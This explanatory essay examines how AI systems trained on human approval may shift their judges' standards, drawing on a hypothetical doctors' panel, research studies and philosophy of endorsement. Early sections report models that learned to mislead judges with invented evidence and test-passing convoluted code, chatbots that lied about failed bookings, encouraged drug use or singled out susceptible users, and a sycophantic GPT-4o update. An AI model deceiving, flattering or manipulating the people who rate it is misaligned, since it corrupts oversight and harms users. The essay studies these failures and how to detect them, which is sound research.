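| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
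|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models learned to invent or select evidence, make consistent arguments for wrong answers, and write tangled programs that passed the judges' own tests. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

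The models were small by today's standards, but the experiment is still the clearest demonstration with real judges. It shows the models exploiting weaknesses the judges already had. The same people judged both kinds of output, in a mixed order as far as they could tell, and nobody measured afterwards whether their standards had changed.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied feedback from users instead of paid judges. They repeatedly retrained an initially well-behaved chatbot on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use when users wanted to hear that, and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

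One scenario simulated by Williams and colleagues comes close to a case where a system gains by changing its judge. A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumes that users who try it enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the harmful consequences, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and they built in the reward for changing the user. They show that ordinary training finds such a reward quickly when it exists.

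In one version of the therapy scenario, only 2% of the users were susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and treated the other 98% properly. This kind of influence barely shows up in averages. If approval among the 2% rises by 80 points, overall approval rises by only 1.6 points. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference from the original model. Paid judges are better protected, because a system usually has no information about who will grade its answer and can learn only what works on the panel as a whole.

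Filtering the training data helped in some scenarios but backfired in another. When a second model removed conversations that looked harmful, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably *sycophantic*: it flattered and agreed with people too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

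OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares people given the new version with people using the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' positive response, which it later called the wrong decision.

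An A/B test is a good way to find out whether a new model causes higher approval, but it can't show that the model deserves that approval, because approval is the measure in doubt. The experts had an outside standard, OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave, and their unease turned out to be better evidence than the test results.

The GPT-4o update was live for a few days, and OpenAI published no evidence that it had changed what users wanted from a chatbot. But the company admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, in a statement that a user reposted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

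### How users rated conversations that might mislead them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Another Claude model classified each conversation by its *disempowerment potential*, the risk that it would leave the user with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. The most common severe risk, that Claude would distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development.

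The researchers also examined a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of positive ratings than average. This was still true when the text suggested that users had actually adopted false beliefs. But when it suggested that they had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, they gave far fewer positive ratings, often because they had already expressed regret.

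This suggests that approval is least reliable where the user hasn't noticed the influence. The evidence is indirect, because only some users leave ratings and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Users may also really want to hand over some decisions. Results for Anthropic's preference model, which stands in for human ratings during training, were more reassuring than the raw ratings. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, selecting replies by the model's scores did not much change the rate of disempowering replies.

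In the same ratings data, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models might have caused the rise, but it was gradual, and users might also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of users might have begun to leave ratings. Sharma and colleagues couldn't attribute the rise to any one of these causes.

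### Do the changes last?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. Their ratings of the first four moved in the intended direction, towards strictness in some cases and leniency in others. The effects were large, with a Cohen's d (the average change measured in standard deviations) between about 0.7 and 1.6, and two weeks later they had grown to between about 1.0 and 2.1. Ratings of the control scenarios didn't change.

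Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, and didn't realise that one was trying to persuade them. A company therefore can't rely on asking its judges whether the system has influenced them. However, the study is small, and its chatbot was instructed to persuade, unlike a system trained on approval. Its results show that a conversation can influence people, but they are a poor guide to how much a panel of doctors would shift while grading.

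*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) used chatbots that had no persuasive goal. In each of three rounds, its 200 participants read people's requests for advice on a dilemma, wrote a reply and answered a questionnaire about their values. In the second round, some talked the dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before replying, while a control group read a fixed text that combined answers from all three. Conversation temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. This result is compatible with the other experiment's, which targeted judgments of particular scenarios, because this one measured people's general values. Since the control group also read AI-generated text, the comparison captures the effect of conversation but not any effect of the content that both groups saw.

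### An exposed panel and an unexposed one

The company can use the same method on the doctors' panel. It recruits a group of doctors and randomly assigns half of them to grade the system's newest answers for twelve weeks. The other half grade the same number of answers to the same questions, written by human doctors. At the start and the end, both halves grade one stored set of answers without knowing their source.

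Suppose the exposed judges' approval of the stored answers rises from 60% to 80%, and the unexposed judges' approval rises from 60% to 65%. The effect of exposure is the difference between the two changes:

(80 − 60) − (65 − 60) = 15 points

The other 5 points come from things that affected both halves, such as new research or the judges' practice at grading. Without the unexposed judges, the company might have blamed all or none of the 20 points on the system.

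Both halves have to do the same amount of grading, or tiredness would differ between them. The interpretation of the 15 points also depends on what the unexposed half grades. If the human-written answers are gentler, the exposed judges may have changed only because they saw more bluntness, as the students in the dot experiments by Levari and colleagues changed their judgments when the mix of colours changed. The company can add a third group that grades human-written answers as blunt as the system's. If that group's approval also rises to 80%, familiarity with bluntness is enough to explain the effect. A fourth group could grade answers from the week 1 version of the system to show whether twelve weeks of further training made a difference.

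Because this experiment detects changes in judges, it can miss a system that exploits weaknesses they had all along. An invented statistic may fool an unexposed doctor the first time she sees one. The final round should therefore also include some of the system's newest answers. If the unexposed doctors approve the new answers much more often than the old ones, and independent checks find no improvement in quality, the system has become more persuasive without changing the judges.

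The number of judges matters more than the number of grades. Suppose the change in approval rate varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 50 doctors in each half, the difference between the two average changes has a standard error of 15 × √(2/50) = 3 points, so a 15-point effect is clear. With five in each half, the standard error is about 9.5 points, and the same result could easily be chance. More grades per doctor won't fix that if the doctors' standards really do change by different amounts.

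*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) illustrates a useful schedule. Its 124 participants first judged a set of moral dilemmas alone, which let the researchers check that the groups had started out alike. A week later, those assigned to an AI discussed 20 dilemmas with it before judging them, and all the participants gave judgments again two weeks after that. A company would need to plan such measurements in advance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that preference datasets usually don't record what each rater saw before, and often lack logs of who received which task, so nobody can reconstruct an unexposed panel afterwards.

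### What can spoil the comparison

Exposed doctors may tell their unexposed colleagues that blunt answers are fine. Some of the system's influence then reaches the unexposed half, which makes the effect look smaller. In the example, if all 5 points of the unexposed doctors' rise came from such conversations, the system's full effect on the exposed doctors would be 20 points, but the calculation would still give 15. The company could assign whole hospitals instead of individual doctors, so that colleagues share the same condition. But doctors in one hospital tend to change together, so ten hospitals may provide little more information than ten doctors.

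Exposure to AI outside the experiment is harder to prevent. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly users by 2025 for ChatGPT alone, and the "unexposed" doctors may consult a chatbot at home or read patient leaflets that one wrote. If they do, the experiment measures only the effect that grading this system adds to their other exposure. Any influence that AI has on all doctors is included in the 5 points, where it looks like an ordinary change in medical opinion. Finding doctors who have avoided AI altogether wouldn't solve the problem, since they probably differ from their colleagues in other ways.

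Such differences are a particular danger if the company doesn't assign judges at random. Suppose it uses its existing panel of general practitioners as the exposed group and hires liver specialists as the unexposed one. The specialists already knew the follow-up data on blunt advice, while the general practitioners read it in a journal during the twelve weeks. Even though both groups started at 60%, approval could rise by 15 points more among the general practitioners without any influence from the system.

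Random assignment can also fail later if people leave. Suppose 100 exposed doctors approve 60% of the answers on average, but 20 of them dislike bluntness and approve only 40%. If those 20 quit, the average among the remaining 80 rises to 65%, although nobody has changed their mind. The company should ask the doctors who quit to grade the stored answers at the end, or at least compare each remaining doctor's grades with their own earlier ones.

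### Did exposure teach the judges or mislead them?

Even a perfect experiment shows only that exposure to the system changed the judges, and a good textbook would change them too. Where answers are right or wrong, the company can find out more by checking which answers gained approval. If the stored set contains 160 medically correct answers and 40 incorrect ones, for example, the company can check whether approval rose for the correct answers, the incorrect ones, or both.

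| | Correct answers approved (of 160) | Incorrect answers approved (of 40) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 112 | 8 | 60% |
| If the system taught the judges | 152 | 8 | 80% |
| If the system misled the judges | 124 | 36 | 80% |

Overall approval is the same in the last two rows, but the judges' verdicts are right for 92% of the answers in one and 64% in the other, compared with 72% at the start. Wen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison by counting how many wrong outputs people approved. The answer key has to come from a source the system hasn't influenced, such as patient outcomes or experts who have plenty of time and haven't seen the system's answers. If doctors who have seen those answers write the key, it may contain the same mistakes as their grades.

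Bluntness has no such answer key, and outcome data help only if people agree on what the outcome should be. If blunt advice gets more patients to stop drinking but makes others avoid their doctor, somebody has to decide how much each result matters. The moral scenarios in the chatbot experiments have the same difficulty, because researchers can measure a move towards strictness but can't mark it as an error.

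One partial substitute is to test whether the direction of the change depends on the system's tendencies or on the question. A company could train one version of the system to favour blunt answers and another to favour gentle ones, then assign doctors to them at random. If each group comes to prefer the style it was shown, their new preferences are weak evidence about which style is better. If both groups come to prefer bluntness, something other than the system's style is probably persuading them. A split between the groups wouldn't prove manipulation, because each version might have presented real advantages of its own style. Whether a change caused in this way is illegitimate is a separate, normative question.

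### Comparing people with who they would have been

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to judge the influence of recommenders, programs that choose what content to show people. They compared the preferences a user develops under a recommender with "natural preference shifts", the way the user's preferences would have changed without its interference. Ideally, this would be how people change when they have access to all content and full control over their own development. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers approximated it with a recommender that picks items at random.

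Their measure takes the items a user chose under the real recommender and estimates how much the user would have valued them with the natural preferences. If the user values them highly now but wouldn't have with the natural preferences, the recommender has changed the user to suit its content. The researchers then trained recommenders to provide value according to the user's present, initial and natural preferences at once. In a simulation with artificial users, the total value was as follows.

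| Recommender | By present preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimises over the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimises over the long term, all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender in the second row got the most engagement by driving users towards a set of preferences that were easier to satisfy. What they ended up choosing had negative value by their initial or natural preferences. The last recommender does well on measures it was trained to improve, as expected, so its loss of about 30% of the engagement is more informative. The method also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, without access to how the artificial users really changed. But the researchers designed those users so that manipulating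 them would increase engagement, and real people's preferences are more complicated.

The doctors' panel has a direct counterpart to this measure. The company shows the system's newest answers to doctors who have graded its work and to doctors who haven't, then compares their approval. The second group's approval is an estimate of what the first group would have thought if they had never graded the system's work.

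The main objection is that the undisturbed path has no special authority. Unexposed doctors still get tired, follow fashions and listen to drug companies. A recommender that picks items at random also shapes what people like. And some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are built to influence people. Carroll and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that natural change isn't guaranteed to be "perfect", and that holding a system to it gives up the chance for AI to help people do better. The commenter on the forum post, who had worked on the 2022 paper, conceded that the approach might block beneficial changes but argued that it at least limits how bad the system's effects can be.

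That defence supports using the baseline as a warning. If there is a gap of 15 points, the company should find out what happened to the exposed doctors before it trains on their latest grades. Subtracting the 15 points automatically requires the further assumption that the unexposed doctors are right. Suppose the system's answers cited the follow-up data, and the exposed doctors checked it and changed their minds. The system would have caused the whole gap, but the correction would remove what those doctors had learned.

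## Does it settle the matter that people endorse the change?

Suppose the company finds a 15-point gap between doctors who graded its system's answers and doctors who didn't. Before it corrects for the gap, it could ask the first group whether they stand by their new standard. *Endorsement* is a person's approval of a change they have undergone. A simple rule would be for the learner to follow the changes that people endorse and ignore the ones they disown.

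This rule has three advantages. First, the company can apply it without having a better theory of good medical advice than its doctors have. It would need such a theory to overrule them, and if it had one, it wouldn't need the panel. Second, the rule respects people's authority over their own standards, since doctors shouldn't need an engineer's permission to change their minds. Third, it works in easy cases. A doctor who looks back at the grades she gave on a tired afternoon will probably reject them, while one who changed her grades because of the follow-up data will stand by them.

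Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the classic account of why endorsing a desire is different from merely having it. It distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from higher-order desires about which first-order desires to have and act on. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, so when he gives in, he acts on a desire he doesn't accept as his own. A willing addict has the same craving and is content to act on it. Like the unwilling addict, a tired doctor may approve an answer while wishing she judged more carefully.

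The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a higher-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. A doctor's wish to be a blunt judge may come from the same habit as her blunt grades. Frankfurt's account also depends on how a person's desires fit together, regardless of how they arose. If data convinced one doctor and repetition wore down another, and both are now content with their standards, his account gives no reason to treat them differently.

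Higher-order desires can change along with the standard they are about. The company therefore has to decide whether it wants the doctor's endorsement from before the change, after it, or on informed reflection.

### Before, after and on reflection

The doctor's earlier self has the advantage that the system hasn't influenced her yet. But she may reject a good change because she hasn't seen the evidence for it. If the company asks her in week 1 whether she wants to become someone who approves of "your drinking is destroying your liver", she may say no because she believes such words drive patients away. The follow-up data would prove her wrong. She could instead agree in advance to any change that comes from good evidence, but then the company has to find out what caused the change, and her approval no longer settles the matter.

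Carroll and colleagues show how easily intuitions about the earlier self can reverse. In one of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In another, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired. The scores are the same in both examples, yet it is tempting to side with Diana's later self, although Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her might be paternalistic.

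People's endorsement of a new standard is some evidence that the change was a genuine revision, because they know more than they did before and have lived with it. But it doesn't settle the matter, because people who have been successfully manipulated also approve of the change. In Anthropic's study of user ratings, for example, people gave positive ratings more often than average to conversations that seemed to have left them with false beliefs.

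A person's later rejection of a change can therefore be much more informative than her approval. Suppose 95% of doctors who changed their standard for good reasons endorse the new one, and so do 75% of those whom the system misled. An endorsement multiplies the odds that the doctor had good reasons by 95/75, or about 1.3. A rejection multiplies the odds that the system misled her by 25/5, or 5. These figures are invented, but the asymmetry will exist whenever most people in both groups approve of the change.

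The third candidate is the doctor as she would be if she were well informed and had thought the matter through. This reflective self would know the follow-up data and recognise empty confidence. Philosophers have long proposed versions of this idea. Richard Brandt imagined an observer who was fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm, while Roderick Firth required the observer to be omniscient. In AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

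Nobody can interview a doctor who has no biases. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to approximate her judgments. One is to correct a real doctor's answers for all her biases, but this requires a complete model of human error, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The other is to put the real doctor in conditions where she has no biases, but people can't reach that state of mind.

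The company also has to decide how to construct the reflective self. In one version, the doctor spends a month reading every study of patient outcomes, and she comes to favour blunt advice because more patients stop drinking after receiving it. In another, she spends the month imagining in detail how each patient feels on reading the answer, and she comes to favour gentleness. Both doctors are better informed than the real one. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that many ways of idealising a person seem reasonable, that they may lead to different values, and that there may be no fact about the person that determines which one is right. To choose between them, the company needs a view about what good judgment is, and relying on endorsement was supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

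This objection is much weaker for fatigue than for bluntness. The choice of construction hardly matters for fatigue, because almost any sensible one will reject grades that a doctor gave while half asleep.

### Judging by one's own lights

The choice between the earlier and the later self also complicates a well-known rule in public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge, a change in how people encounter their options, should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In a 2019 paper named after that phrase, L. A. Paul and Sunstein considered nudges that change the judgments people will make afterwards. In such cases, the rule may not give a single answer. The panel will judge gentle answers to be better if it stays gentle and blunt ones to be better if it becomes blunt, so the company could satisfy the rule either way.

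Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group and takes a weighted average of their values, which avoids having to pick one self. Suppose a doctor's earlier self gives gentle answers 7 points and blunt ones 4, while her later self gives them 5 and 8. If the later self has weight w and the earlier self has weight 1 − w, gentle answers score 7 − 2w and blunt ones 4 + 4w. Blunt answers score higher when w is more than one half.

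The result depends on the weights, and a system can influence the weights that some natural methods produce. If the company weights every week equally, a system that gets the panel to prefer bluntness before week 7 creates a majority of weeks with that preference. The average also assumes that a point means the same to both selves. Carroll and colleagues describe how the selves could report their scores strategically. Bob's original self could exaggerate his dislike of conspiracy theories enough to outvote the believer he might become. The believer could then exaggerate in return, and the two would go on exaggerating indefinitely.

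### A decision process whose rewards change

The standard mathematical model of an AI system's choices is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, written θ, which include everything about a person that affects their evaluations. Each one has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule becomes

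T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Carroll and colleagues use a model they call a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. It specifies the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. An action can therefore change the person who will evaluate the next action.

A reward function in this model can also score moments when the person will be in a different cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person might come to have, as in Bob's case. The designer then has to specify which reward function's scores count at each step.

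In Bob's case, his original self gives 10 points when the system does nothing and −100 when it shows him a conspiracy theory. His believing self gives −100 and 100. Bob starts with his original preferences, becomes a believer after being shown a theory, and goes back to his original preferences whenever the system does nothing. Over ten steps, two simple policies have these totals:

| Whose scores count | Never show theories | Always show them |
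|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

In the second row, Bob's original self scores the first step at −100 and the believer scores the other nine at 100 each. In the third row, the believer scores all ten. If only the final scores count, the system should convert Bob even if it has just one step, because the believer it creates will give that step 100 points. The facts and each self's scores are the same in every row, so the only disagreement is about whose scores to use.

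Carroll and colleagues compare eight such targets, partly using two other examples. In one, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. In the other, a reader loses trust because of clickbait.

| Target | Whose preferences score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
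| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob, even in one step |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Still makes Derek a poet and serves clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system must leave the path of their preferences unchanged | Often rules out everything except inaction |
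| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, ignoring all later steps | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose the set, and the system may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often rules out everything except inaction |

ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to satisfy everyone. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could have. The system then picks a qualifying policy that can't be improved under one reward function without scoring worse under another. For Bob, only inaction qualifies. A similar rule for the panel would allow blunt answers only if the week 1 doctors and the week 12 doctors both preferred them to current practice. It would rule out every revision that the earlier doctors would have refused.

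The first target corresponds to endorsement by the earlier self, and the third to endorsement by the later self. Carroll and colleagues list coherent extrapolated volition under the privileged reward. They also suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles the final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

They conclude that each target either leads to unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. The evidence is a set of small constructed examples, which show that the failures can happen but not how often they would. Some of the verdicts, such as what the assistant should do for Derek, are the researchers' own moral judgments. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

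The model also leaves out people's preferences about which preferences to have, which were central for Frankfurt. Its reward functions score actions and situations, but they can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future versions should allow this. Bob could then state that he doesn't want to become a believer, whatever he would read afterwards. But the believer could state that he is glad he became one, so the designer would still have to choose between them.

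### Endorsement as one condition among several

If endorsement isn't enough, it might still be necessary. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should try to improve people's well-being within five constraints, one of which they call reflective endorsement. Let τ be everything that happens between the person and the system, and θ_T the person's preferences at the final time T. The constraint is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

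where D measures how dissatisfied the person is with τ when they look back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Despite the word "reflective", the judge is the later self. A panel that the system had won over with confident phrasing would pass easily.

The other constraints might cover cases that this one misses. *Epistemic integrity* requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind people's preferences not be expected to grow, which would rule out persuading doctors with invented statistics. It doesn't help if the doctors merely got used to bluntness, since they may not have acquired a false belief. *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. A doctor who enjoys blunt phrasing but is committed to keeping patients in treatment would have such a conflict, though it disappears if her commitments erode as well.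 A fifth constraint, *empowerment under uncertainty*, favours keeping people's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

*Bounded influence* limits how far people's preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline. Suppose the company sets the limit at 10 points of approval, and the gap between exposed and unexposed doctors grows steadily from zero in week 1 to 15 points in week 12. The system exceeds the limit in week 9. The limit blocks the change even if the doctors learned from real studies that the system cited, just as an automatic correction for the gap would.

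The five constraints together are stricter than endorsement alone, but they don't separate revision from error in the hardest case, where the doctors believe nothing false and are happy with their new standard. Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch, leaving open the tolerances, the baseline and the measure of dissatisfaction. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's preferences were already developing in a harmful way, as in addiction.

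### A panel judges on behalf of others

The argument that people have authority over their own standards is most convincing when the standard concerns their own lives, as when a patient decides how she wants to hear bad news. The doctors on the panel are grading answers for other people, so their satisfaction with a new standard has less authority. Similarly, a judge who has come to prefer harsher sentences may be glad of the change, but that doesn't make the sentences just.

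*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF graders usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, even though developers often describe RLHF as a way to match a system to human preferences. The grades are therefore evidence about whether the response meets those narrower criteria. The paper proposes that a general-purpose assistant should aim at the ideal of a good assistant, according to standards negotiated by everyone with a stake in the matter. Among other things, a good assistant would let people's values grow through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection without manipulating them.

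Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think asking what people would want if better informed is enough. It works when people's preferences change because they learned facts, discovered what they enjoy, or thought harder. But preferences also change when people drift, adapt to oppressive surroundings, or deliberately take up a new way of life. In those cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, the new preferences are no more informed than the old ones, so more information doesn't show which to follow.

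Under this proposal, we would ask whether the panel's new standard serves patients better, rather than whether the doctors endorse it. That is a better question, and doctors can be content with their standard while being wrong about that. But someone has to define what serving patients well involves, and their standards can drift too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to decide the content of the ideal.

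### Asking whether a change is a gain in wisdom

One study has tried to directly collect judgments about changes in values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult messages to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in responding and summarised their answers as a short list, called a *values card*, which they could edit.

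The participants then compared values. The researchers called one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first might clarify what was really important about the second, or balance it with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and answered whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

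Participants agreed to a striking extent, given the topics. The arrows contained only one small circle, in which each value was judged wiser than the one before. Participants also saw their own value placed between one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. In the abortion scenario, the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion themselves rose in the ranking as more judgments came in, although nobody had told the system to treat these women as experts. The ranking method gives a value more credit for beating values that have themselves beaten others. When the researchers simply counted votes, the same value fell slightly.

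The near absence of circles is weaker evidence of shared wisdom than it seems, because chance alone might produce only a few. A graph with 85 values and 100 arrows must contain at least 16 independent loops. If the arrows pointed in random directions, a loop of three values would form a circle one time in four, and a loop of five one time in sixteen.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4 chose the transitions and wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. For the panel, one story might describe a doctor who soothed her patients until she realised they had never understood the danger. Another might describe a doctor who shocked his patients until he realised the frightened ones had stopped coming. Many readers could approve of both changes,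 even though they go in opposite directions. A fair test would give different readers equally persuasive stories for each direction and compare the results.

Even then, the readers would be approving the reasons in the story. Their approval would show that somebody could wisely move from gentleness to bluntness, but the panel may have made the same move because it was tired or used to the tone. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the invented stories with descriptions of real transitions from people's conversations, which would help only if those descriptions were accurate. The judgment would then depend on how the change came about, which process-based accounts address.

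The moral graph has since become part of a larger programme. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents it as an early example of "thick models of value", structured descriptions meant to give AI systems and institutions a common language for values. Kanwal and Tran object that this programme mostly describes what coherence between the levels should look like and provides no mechanisms to produce it.

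### What an outsider's approval adds

The readers of these stories were outsiders who hadn't lived through the changes they judged. A company could similarly ask other doctors, or patients, whether the panel's new standard is an improvement. Patients have a claim to be heard because the answers are for them. Other doctors are useful because, if they haven't been grading the system's answers, their approval is less likely to come from the influence in question.

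That second benefit depends on the outside doctors being independent. Suppose each one approves of a justified change 90% of the time and an unjustified one 20% of the time. One approval multiplies the odds that the change was justified by 4.5, and five independent approvals multiply them by more than 1,800. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all the outside doctors have drifted in the same way as the panel, perhaps because they use similar chatbots at work, and would therefore approve of the unjustified change 90% of the time too. Five approvals then multiply the odds by only about 10, and asking more doctors can't raise that figure above 10. The company would do better to look for reviewers with different habits and sources of information.

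Outsiders who haven't drifted can make the opposite mistake and reject blunt advice, as the panel did in week 1, because they haven't seen the follow-up data. The company should send them the original studies rather than the system's account of them, because the system's confident phrasing may persuade them as it did the panel.

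## Does it settle the matter how the change came about?

Follow-up data may convince one doctor and repetition may wear down another, yet both may now be glad they changed. Since both endorse the change, only their histories distinguish the two cases. This is the best argument for judging a change by its *provenance*, meaning its causal history, including who or what brought it about and how.

Only the first doctor's change depended on whether blunt advice works, so a learner can get different evidence about good medical advice from the two doctors' identical grades. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the data would have convinced the first doctor with probability 0.8 if blunt advice is better and 0.1 if it isn't. Her change then multiplies the odds that blunt advice is better by eight. If repetition would have won the second doctor over with probability 0.7 in either case, his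 change leaves the odds where they were.

### Three people who come to love jazz

In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) counts replacing, adding or refining a value as a change of values. Clara, for example, used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Any of these changes could come about in a good or a bad way. Later in the same series of posts, Ammann therefore argues that the legitimacy of a change depends on the process that led to it, not on the value that results, and gives three cases.

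Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive substances to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommender system shows Finley a stream of jazz videos, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Since all three end up loving jazz, the merits of jazz can't explain why Elsa's case seems worse than Daniel's.

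Ammann explains the difference by how far the person determined the process and how far they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel chose to explore jazz and could have stopped at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to choose. Finley falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but the platform's commercial interests shaped what it showed, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

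Ammann presents this as a starting point and concedes that self-determination doesn't explain everything about legitimacy. Legitimacy may have degrees and grey areas, and the account still needs testing on parenting and education. One reader suggested that some changes may be acceptable even if nobody can stop partway, like crossing a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle is dangerous. Ammann saw the appeal of this, and accepted that the account would also forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. The justification for accepting this is that abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse.

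The doctor who got used to bluntness is most like Finley. He chose the job and could have resigned, but he didn't choose what appeared on his screen, and he couldn't steer a change he hadn't noticed. A company could improve his position by regularly showing the panel how its grades have changed.

Ammann takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. An elected government can be legitimate and still govern badly. Similarly, a careful doctor may be convinced by a study that later turns out to be wrong. On a purely procedural view, the learner should follow her anyway. This is easy to accept for Daniel's taste in music, which affects only him, but the doctor's honest mistake would harm her patients.

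### Learning to value something

Daniel's case draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's theory of *aspiration*, the process by which people work to acquire a value they can't yet fully appreciate. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard describes a student who listens to classical music partly to get a good grade. The student is embarrassed that grades motivate her, because she wants to become someone who responds to the music itself. She understands part of her reason for listening now, but only her future self will fully understand the rest.

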